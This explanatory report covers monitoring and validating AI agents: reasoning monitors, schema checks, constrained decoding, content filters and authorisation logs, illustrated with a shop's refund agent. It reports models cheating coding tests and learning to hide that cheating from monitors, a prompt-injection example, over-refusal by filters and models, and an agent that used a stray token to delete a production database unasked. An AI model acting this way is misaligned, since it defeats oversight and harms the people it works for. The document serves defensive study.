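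Agent monitors examine individual runs. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4o to read the reasoning and actions of models during training on coding tasks. Some models had learned to cheat, as Yang and colleagues describe, for example by inserting a command that ended a program before its tests could fail. The monitor looked for such shortcuts and caught more of them when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, because models often wrote plainly that they intended to get round the tests.

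This setting was favourable because the developer controlled the tasks, could see the full reasoning and knew what a typical cheat looked like. The results therefore don't show what share of misbehaviour a developer catches once customers use its agents for their own work. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning from Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable, a trade-off called the "monitorability tax".

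### How far can monitors rely on written reasoning?

The main argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is that models write it because it improves their answers. If a model needs several written steps to plan a harmful action, those steps should contain evidence of the plan. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that, for this reason, hard questions make the reasoning more informative. It also cites MonitorBench, a benchmark in which monitors did better when a planted condition shaped the intermediate steps than when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer.

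An easy decision may leave no such evidence, because the shop's agent can approve a simple refund without working anything out in writing. Detection also depends on the monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites another evaluation in which how much a model's reasoning helped a reader predict whether its answer was right depended heavily on the reader's capability and on whether the reader could also see the original request.

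Researchers disagree about how well monitoring works when a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT), which should be the most favourable case. Some researchers argue that models then struggle to evade a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that this necessity doesn't guarantee that monitoring works. Both can be true if the first describes a tendency and the second an exception, but an organisation that wants to rule out a certain kind of misbehaviour has to take the exceptions seriously.

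Training can make a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for reasoning that revealed cheating could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it. A developer who uses a reasoning monitor to find problems should therefore be wary of also using its results as a training signal. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by contrast, treats readable reasoning as a goal developers can train for directly. If this works reliably, developers could partly choose how monitorable their models are, and monitorability could improve as models do.

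Some of the disagreement comes from confusing faithfulness with monitorability, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each needs its own evidence. Reasoning is faithful if it correctly reflects what led to the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour in question. Suppose the shop's agent writes "the customer threatened a bad review" before every improper refund, although the threat had no effect on its decision. The sentence would be unfaithful, but a monitor could use it to find the improper refunds. Reasoning could also be faithful but too long or too technical for the monitor to follow.

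The shop can test monitorability without settling whether the reasoning is faithful. It would have the same judge assess a set of good and bad refund runs twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and compare the misses and false alarms. If the reasoning reduces the misses without adding many false alarms, it is worth recording for that kind of error. The shop would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's model, the judge or the amount of reasoning the provider reveals changes.

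## What does output validation check?

The monitors described so far mostly find problems after an agent has acted. Output validation comes earlier, and often relies on rules that give the same result every time. For a refund, the output to check is the tool call. Suppose the shop's agent writes this one, with a zero too many:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-20417",
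    "amount_eur": 4800,
    "reason": "faulty"
  }
}
```

Software can check the call and the agent's written answer in layers.

| Layer | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text is valid JSON, a common format for exchanging data | The last brace is missing |
| Schema | The required fields are present and have the right types | The amount is "four hundred and eighty" |
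| Business rules | The values fit the shop's records and limits | The amount is higher than the order total |
| Groundedness | The source documents support the output | The reason is "faulty", but the customer complained about the colour |
| Formal policy check | The conclusion follows from the written policy | The agent approves a refund on day 45 under a 30-day limit |

The call for 4,800 euros passes the first two layers, because 4800 is a valid number. JSON Schema, the usual language for describing such formats, can also set a fixed maximum, but it can't look up the order. For that, the shop needs a rule in ordinary code:

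amount ≤ order total − earlier refunds on the same order

The order total is 480 euros, so the rule rejects the call. The code has to read the total from the order database, because an agent that supplied both numbers could get both wrong. The rule would still accept a mistaken refund of 48 euros. It would also accept the correct amount of 480 euros even if the agent wasn't entitled to pay it.

### Constrained decoding

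Developers can enforce syntax and much of a schema while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities:

1. Software turns the schema into rules about what text may come next.
2. Before each token, it works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking those rules.
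3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It selects a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and returns to step 2 until the output is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express steps 3 and 4 as

P_C(s) = P(s) · 1[s ∈ V] / Z

P(s) is the model's original probability for token s, and V is the set of allowed tokens. The term 1[s ∈ V] equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Z is the total original probability of the allowed tokens.

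Here is a simplified example for the amount field, which treats each continuation as a single token.

| Continuation | Original probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 4800 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| "480 euros" (text in quotation marks) | 0.25 | 0 |
| about 480 | 0.10 | 0 |

The allowed outputs have a total probability, Z, of 0.65 before masking, so dividing by Z raises each one's probability by about half. Masking removes both invalid formats, but it also makes the wrong amount, 4800, more likely, because it fits the schema as well as the correct amount, 480, does.

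Masking can also create an error. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that would have written "89,000" where the format requires "89000". With the comma blocked, the model might write "890000" instead. A European shop runs a similar risk if its agent tends to write "480,00" with a decimal comma.

### Which parts of a schema does the software enforce?

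Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on schemas from a collection of nearly 10,000 real ones. They measured how often each system accepted a schema and produced output that complied with it. These are the results for four of the systems.

| Type of schema | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 96% | 93% | 89% | 86% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 86% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
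| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 41% | 28% | 9% | Under 1% |

The two commercial services ran different models from the open-source systems, so the comparison is rough. All four handled simple function calls, such as a refund call, fairly well.

*STAGE* (2026) reports that XGrammar accepted 798 of the 851 schemas in its test set. But a system may accept a schema without enforcing all of it. In Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, XGrammar refused only 38 of 5,047 schemas but wrongly allowed about 3.4 million tokens during the test. llguidance wrongly allowed only 429 tokens but blocked about 1.5 million valid ones. Picard works for .txt, whose own product had no errors in this test. *GRID* (2026) gives some independent support for the finding about XGrammar, reporting that it ignores limits on values by default.

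A shop can set a maximum refund in its schema, but the AI provider may not enforce it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists minimum and maximum among the features its structured outputs don't support. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's helper libraries remove such limits from the schema and add them to the field's description as text. Some then check the response against the original schema. According to a comparison by .txt, last verified in February 2026, Gemini silently ignores properties it doesn't support. A shop that sets a maximum refund of 1,000 euros should therefore test the limit with a larger amount.

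Even a fully supported schema doesn't guarantee a usable call. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its token limit.

### Checking afterwards and trying again

The alternative is to let the model write freely, check the finished output, and ask for another attempt if it fails. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared the two approaches on 9,558 real schemas in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*. For the retry method, they gave the model up to five further attempts and told it what was wrong each time.

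| Model and method | Schemas with valid output | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, provider's structured output | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retries | 86% at first, 94% at the end | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, provider's structured output | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retries | 91% at first, 98% at the end | 3.1 s |

Most of the advantage came from the first attempt, since these models usually followed the schema without any constraint. The error messages helped mainly with difficult schemas, and on easier ones, retrying without them worked about as well. Lee and colleagues caution that models have seen a lot of JSON in training, so constrained decoding may still be better for unfamiliar formats.

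Retrying also works with rules that a mask can't enforce, including the comparison with the order total. But the error message can help an agent pass the rule without correcting its mistake. If the message includes the refund limit of 480 euros, the agent will probably request 480. If the agent had opened the wrong customer's order, the second call would pass and the money would go to the wrong person.

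### Does a required format make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding lowers the quality of answers. Geng and colleagues found small gains on three reasoning tasks. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that models with published weights lost accuracy, but attributed most of the loss to the prompt. Asking for a format lowered these models' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when only asked for a format, though one did much worse when masking enforced formats other than JSON. By contrast, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) found that the prompt had only a small effect on mathematics problems, between 0.2 and 5.2 points, and attributed the losses to masking.

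Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, reasoning and expected format stay the same and the mask allows that answer. With masking, the answer's probability is its original probability divided by the product of its tokens' Z values. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability can't fall. However, the proof counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so the model that would have written "89,000" had already failed before masking. A person reading the answer would say that masking spoiled it. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how researchers score answers.

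*The Format Tax* and *The Hidden Cost* both found that models did better when they worked out an answer freely before putting it into the required format.

A valid format is weak evidence that the values are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract information into a given schema. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference answers. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and the tests turned off the models' reasoning where possible. The share of harmful errors would be lower than the 20.2% of values that didn't match, but a schema check would catch none of those errors.

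### Agreement with source documents

A groundedness check compares an output with its source documents. If the agent's email promises free return shipping, the check looks for support in the shop's policy. A simple version searches the source for the names and numbers in the output. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), from the company FlowX, adds arithmetic between fields, which could confirm that the item prices add up to the order total. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) points out that such surface checks miss invented claims in paraphrased text, while methods that compare several generated answers need more computation.

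Tests with artificial errors can make these checks look better than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors and reported their F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses wrong answers or flags correct ones. A perfect score is 1. Every detector scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, an older benchmark with artificial errors, but below 0.7 on errors that arose naturally. On one set of documents, scores fell by a further 0.09 to 0.23 when the text was longer than 5,000 characters, as many refund policies are.

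Some systems also rewrite the answers they flag. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), human annotators had marked errors in 80.8% of the flagged answers, so nearly one in five repairs started with an answer in which they had found none. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, so the system never repaired them.

### Automated reasoning about policies

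Formal checks translate a written policy into logic and test whether an answer follows from it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Amazon's version, Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first turns the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. Three models then translate each answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the three translations and tests the conclusion against the rules.

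The shop's rule might be

refund allowed ⇔ faulty ∧ days since delivery ≤ 30

Suppose the agent tells a customer, "Your headphones are faulty, so you can have a refund." The premise is that the headphones are faulty, and the conclusion is that the policy allows a refund. The solver would find that the conclusion is possible but doesn't follow from the premise, because it is true 12 days after delivery and false after 45. It would return both cases, and the agent could then look up the delivery date.

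An and colleagues compared this method with others on 563 answers about written policies, running each answer three times. SelfCheckGPT and MiniCheck are earlier methods for detecting unsupported claims.

| Method | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 21.1% | 86.3% |
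| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 84.4% |

Amazon's method approved the fewest bad answers of these four, but it also withheld approval from about 85% of the good ones. Its reported "soundness" of 99.4% is less impressive than it sounds. The figure is the share of all decisions that weren't wrong approvals, so a check that approved nothing would score 100%. Ten of the 179 answers that Amazon's method approved were wrong. Amazon's researchers were testing their own product, and they made the bad answers by removing or contradicting conditions in good ones. They acknowledge that real errors may differ.

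The translation into logic is a weak point. When Amazon's software translated Ryanair's refund policy, it included the general rule that passengers who miss a flight get no refund but did not make an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, wrong approvals on 62 test cases fell from two to none, and the share of good answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls checking the meaning of such translations an open challenge. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Equivalence is useful evidence that the translation is correct, although a model could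 make the same mistake both times.

### What a validation record should keep

A pass means only that the output met the rules as someone had written them. If the shop forgot to update its rules when it cut the return limit, the solver would correctly prove that the old rules allow a refund on day 45. The record therefore needs the version of each rule as well as the result:

```json
{
  "tool_call_id": "call_3Fq9",
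  "attempt": 1,
  "rule": "refund_within_order_total",
  "rule_version": "2026-10-14",
  "values": { "amount_eur": 4800, "available_eur": 480 },
  "result": "fail",
  "replaced_by": "call_7Lm1"
}
```

The last field links the rejected call to the one that replaced it. If the software repairs an output itself, it should store both versions. Along with its result, Amazon's check returns the logical translation, a confidence score and often the rules behind the result. If the shop saves these details, an investigator can examine the reasoning.

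Retry software can easily lose the record of the first attempt. One method that Lee and colleagues tested discards each failed output and starts again. An application that logs only the accepted call will record a refund of 480 euros but not the earlier, rejected call for 4,800 euros.

The number of attempts also affects how reliable a pass is. An and colleagues had a model revise rejected answers up to ten times, using each check's feedback. For 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer, Amazon's check approved one answer, while three of the more lenient checks eventually approved all 14. Those approvals would look like successes in a record of only the final results.

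Rejected attempts can also point to errors that the rules miss. If the share of first calls with an amount above the order total rises from 1% to 8%, the agent may also be making more mistakes below the total, which the rule accepts. Constrained decoding leaves no rejected attempts to count, because it blocks invalid tokens before the model can write them. If the shop runs the model itself, it could instead record Z, the total probability the model gave to valid tokens before the others were blocked. A Z of 0.65 at the amount field would mean that the model had put 35% of its probability on something other than a valid number.

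## What do content filters detect?

Content filters check for material such as a threat in a customer's message or an insult in the agent's reply, usually before the model answers or while it is generating the answer. The shop's validation rules can stop a refund of 4,800 euros, but they don't detect threats or insults.

### From a written policy to an action

Developers build a filter in five steps:

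1. They write a policy that defines each prohibited category and its exceptions.
2. They collect examples of allowed and prohibited text. People label real messages under the policy, or a language model generates artificial ones.
3. They train a classifier on the examples. It gives each new text a score for every category, often between 0 and 1.
4. They set a threshold for each category.
5. They choose what happens when a score exceeds the threshold. The software can block the text, show a warning, ask a person to review it or send the request to another model.

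Many policies start from the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) list twelve: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate speech, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, defamation and sexual content. They left specialised advice out of their tests. Medical or legal advice can count as safe if it tells the user to consult a professional, and they found that current filters can't check this consistently.

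Two filters can disagree because their policies differ. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared Meta's Llama Guard with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and found low agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30), about half that between Qwen3Guard and a third filter, MD-Judge. Llama Guard's categories emphasize privacy and intellectual property, while politically sensitive topics are among Qwen3Guard's largest categories. A company that replaced one with the other would start blocking different messages, even if each filter applied its policy perfectly.

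### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a filter scores 10,000 customer messages for threats, and 100 of them contain one.

| Threshold | Threats missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 800 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 25 more threats and blocks 190 more harmless messages, or about eight for each extra threat caught. Lowering it again to 0.2 blocks 60 more harmless messages for each extra threat caught.

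Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combines the two kinds of error in one formula:

R = (1 − π) FA + π λ Miss

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and FA and Miss are the filter's false-alarm and miss rates. The weight λ is the number of wrongful blocks that would be as bad as one miss. If the shop sets λ at 20, the formula is lowest at a threshold of 0.5, where it equals (200 + 20 × 15) / 10,000 = 0.05. The best of the three thresholds is 0.9 if λ is 5 and 0.2 if λ is 100. The shop has to choose λ itself, and the customers whose messages it wrongly blocks have no say in the choice.

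A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the text is harmful. Hu tested six general-purpose language models as filters, and all were overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores by a single fitted number cut this error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it can't improve the order in which a model ranks texts, which matters if the shop wants people to review the doubtful cases. When Hu set aside the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on 24.7% of the remaining texts.

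Qwen3Guard has a coarser setting. It labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator chooses between a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested the smallest version on harmless messages that resemble hate speech. In ten languages, it flagged 40–50% of them in loose mode and 78–85% in strict mode. The average scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator has to choose a mode in advance and should therefore expect somewhat worse results.

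### Trained classifiers, policy readers and probes

Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are dedicated classifiers, often called guard models, which developers make by training a language model further to label text. Llama Guard 4 returns "safe" or "unsafe" and a category. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard also report whether the main model refused the request, and one version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer token by token as the main model writes it. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, so it needs little enough compute to run on every message. But these models learn their categories in training, so changing a category usually means retraining them.

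Other filters read the policy each time they run. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which OpenAI released with published weights in October 2025. The operator supplies a written policy along with the text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before labeling the text. The shop could add a rule about customers who threaten bad reviews and start using it the same day.

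TechInformed reports two limits of this approach that OpenAI acknowledges: classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and the computing time can make it impractical to check everything. Language models also don't always follow the policy they receive. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), some models blocked requests that mentioned harmful procedures even though the stated criterion allowed them. The models seemed to rely on general safety habits instead. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard returns can help a reviewer, but it is weak evidence of why the model chose a label, because OpenAI's technical report on the two models (2025) lists hallucinated reasoning among the problems the company observed.

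A probe uses the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the probes that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. The basic calculation is

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ turns the result into a probability. In training, the method averages the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a whole answer.

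A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations that the main model computes anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A probe's errors are also more independent of a separate classifier's errors than two such classifiers' errors are of each other, so combining a probe with a classifier works well. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

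### The cost of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic generates the training examples for these filters from a policy it calls a constitution. The first version of the filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs.

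| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Requests refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small filter, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and a larger filter for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

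In the last design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the final score weights the two nearly equally. Cunningham and colleagues tried this design for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used the least compute and was the hardest to get past in their tests, but it refused slightly more requests than the two designs before it.

These rates include all refusals, right or wrong. They are low partly because the policy covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about. A shop shouldn't expect rates this low from a filter that covers insults and threats.

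### How often are filters wrong?

Hu compared four dedicated guards with the six general-purpose models on the same English texts, about half of them harmful. The general-purpose models flagged 32.9% of the harmless texts on average, and all four guards flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so its developers had not designed it to detect many of the texts it missed.

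*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found the opposite problem with ShieldGemma, whose models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. The two studies used different texts, and *TRACE* included models' written reasoning as well as requests. A published error rate therefore may not show which kind of mistake a filter will make more often with the shop's messages.

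Filters also make fewer mistakes on ordinary messages than on deliberately difficult tests. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its filter flagged between about 6% and 15% of the harmless requests in two difficult test sets, but only 3.7–5.1% of harmless text requests from real traffic. At the real-traffic rates, a shop that receives 1,000 harmless messages a day would still wrongly block 37 to 51 of them.

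### Languages and dialects

Sabadin and colleagues tested filters in eleven languages, using messages that native speakers had written or checked. Some of the harmless messages quoted hate speech to criticise it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or open insults. These are some of the results for two of the larger filters.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
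|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters flagged less of everything in Hindi, including hate speech, so someone who checked only for wrongful blocking would conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best.

Larger models didn't solve this. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often a filter scored a hateful message above a harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance. The average across nine languages rose from 65% with the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% with the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%.

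The test was harsh because the harmless messages were meant to look hateful, and developers had built the guards to screen requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company. The gaps between languages are more informative than the absolute rates because the researchers gave each filter the same kind of test in every language.

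*Bielik Guard* (2026) found that multilingual filters wrongly flagged 16–17% of Polish prompts. More than 92% of the texts that the smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged were safe by that model's own definition. The paper promotes a competing filter made for Polish, but Sabadin and colleagues also found high rates of wrongful flagging in Polish.

Filters make similar errors with dialects of the same language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and others in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the problem was in the training labels. Labellers called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. A shop that serves several countries should therefore measure both kinds of error separately for each language and, if possible, each dialect.

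### Claude Fable 5 and routing to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the filters would flag some harmless requests.

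That is far higher than the 0.05% of requests in the earlier trial. A session can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Fable 5's filters also covered much more. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it included a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, because a filter that blocks these is less likely to miss a dangerous one. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter filter, which also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

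Anthropic later narrowed the biology filter. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, so most of the earlier switches had probably involved requests that the revised policy allows, such as questions about lab results.

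Users get somewhat worse answers when the weaker model responds. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted, though those tasks may have been harder.

### What a filter decision leaves in the log

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what a developer receives when a filter stops a request. The response has a success status code, the stop reason "refusal", and usually a category and a short explanation, so a monitor that counts only error codes would miss the refusal. If another model then answers, the response names that model and lists each attempt.

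For about an hour afterwards, the service may send messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses contain no new refusal, so counting refusals underestimates how often the weaker model answered. The documented fields also don't include the filter's score, threshold or policy version, so the shop can't use them to tell whether a request narrowly exceeded the threshold or whether a later version of the filter would have allowed it.

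Anthropic's billing rules give an indirect clue about filter accuracy. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in categories where it has measured few false positives. As of September, these categories included biology but not cybersecurity.

Some filter actions have left users no record. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew the next day after complaints. Developers affected by such a limit would see only a worse answer. The current documentation lists a visible refusal category for work that could help build competing models.

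### Purpose, context and the refund

A filter classifies the text it receives, but harm often depends on something else, such as the user's purpose. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request about such work could come from a drug researcher or a poisoner. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old to keep a chat secret from their mother. An unknown adult might send it to isolate the child, or an older sibling might send it to keep a present a surprise.

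A filter that checks only an email's text also can't detect errors that depend on facts outside it. For example, "Your refund is on its way" is a harmless sentence, but it is false if the payment service has declined the refund.

Harm can also be spread across many messages. Thirty polite complaints from thirty accounts may each pass the filter, even if one person wrote them all to collect refunds for goods that worked. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests.

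Tool calls are a particular problem because their wording says little about their effect. If the shop filtered the agent's refund call, it might store this:

```json
{
  "tool_call_id": "call_8Kd2",
  "policy_version": "2026-10-02",
  "threshold": 0.5,
  "scores": {
    "violent_crimes": 0.001,
    "non_violent_crimes": 0.004,
    "hate_speech": 0.001,
    "privacy": 0.012
  },
  "action": "allow"
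}
```

The filter correctly passes the refund in every category, because an instruction to pay 480 euros for faulty headphones contains nothing hateful, violent or sexual. The scores would be the same if the headphones worked or the agent had already paid the customer.

Some newer guards judge an agent's proposed action together with the user's request and the earlier steps. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 configurations of such guards on 1,220 tool calls. Translating the user's request and changing nothing else raised one guard's false-positive rate by 5 percentage points and another's miss rate on harmful calls by 7.4 points. The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was unaffected, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request. If it worked the same way in the shop, it would give the same verdict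 on a refund whether or not the customer had asked for it.

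## Why can ordinary logs not show whether an action was authorised?

Before paying out the 480 euros, the payment service checks the agent's credentials, such as a password or an access token (a string that software accepts as proof of identity). This check, called authentication, establishes who or what is making the request. Authorisation is permission for a particular action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token but lack the authority for a specific request. A log entry can therefore record the right agent, the right time and a successful payment without showing that anyone had permitted the refund.

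Many services also check what a token allows before they act on a request, but a token can allow much more than anyone intended.

### A valid token and a deleted database

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* gives the account of PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane. He said the incident took nine seconds and began when the agent ran into a problem with credentials in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent then found a token elsewhere in the company's files and used it to delete a storage volume.

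Crane said PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. But the token gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's description of the incident, confirms that the deletion request was authenticated and that Railway's software treated it like a request from any other script. Railway later recovered the data and introduced a 48-hour delay for such deletions.

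A log of this request would show a valid token and a successful deletion. The deletion was authorised in the sense that the token allowed it, but PocketOS had created the token for another purpose, and according to Abdelwahab, nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

### Delegation, scope and intention

Suppose the returns manager has told the shop's agent to refund faulty goods, up to 500 euros per order, until the end of November. The marketing manager has also told it to make goodwill payments of up to 50 euros to customers whose parcels arrived late. Each instruction is a delegation, a grant of authority from a principal (here, a manager) to an agent. The agent uses the same payment service account for both tasks.

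Someone who asks whether the refund was authorised could be asking any of three questions.

| Question | For the 480 euros | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under which delegation did the action run? | Was the agent working for the returns manager or the marketing manager? | A link between this payment and one delegation |
| Was the action within the delegation's scope? | Were the amount, the order and the date within the limits? | The terms of the delegation at the time, and the details of the payment |
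| Did the person intend it? | Did the manager want this customer to have the money? | The original instruction, and often the manager's own account |

The payment is within the returns manager's limit but far above the marketing manager's, so nobody can tell whether it was within scope without knowing which manager delegated it.

An action can also be within scope but unintended. A customer might attach a document with the hidden sentence "Approve the full refund", and the agent might obey it. In this attack, called prompt injection, a model treats text planted in its source material as an instruction. The refund would still run under the returns manager's delegation and stay below 500 euros. To detect the attack, an investigator would need to know where the instruction came from. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using one structure to record who passed authority to whom and a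 separate one to record where each piece of content came from.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority to perform an action that the person requesting it is not permitted to take.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the directory where it stored them, which also held the company's billing file. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write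 there and let it overwrite the file.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, with no way to specify which one it was using. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission, so someone who checked the code before then would have found nothing wrong.

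*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same failure for AI agents. If R is the set of permitted accesses, a confused deputy acts when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

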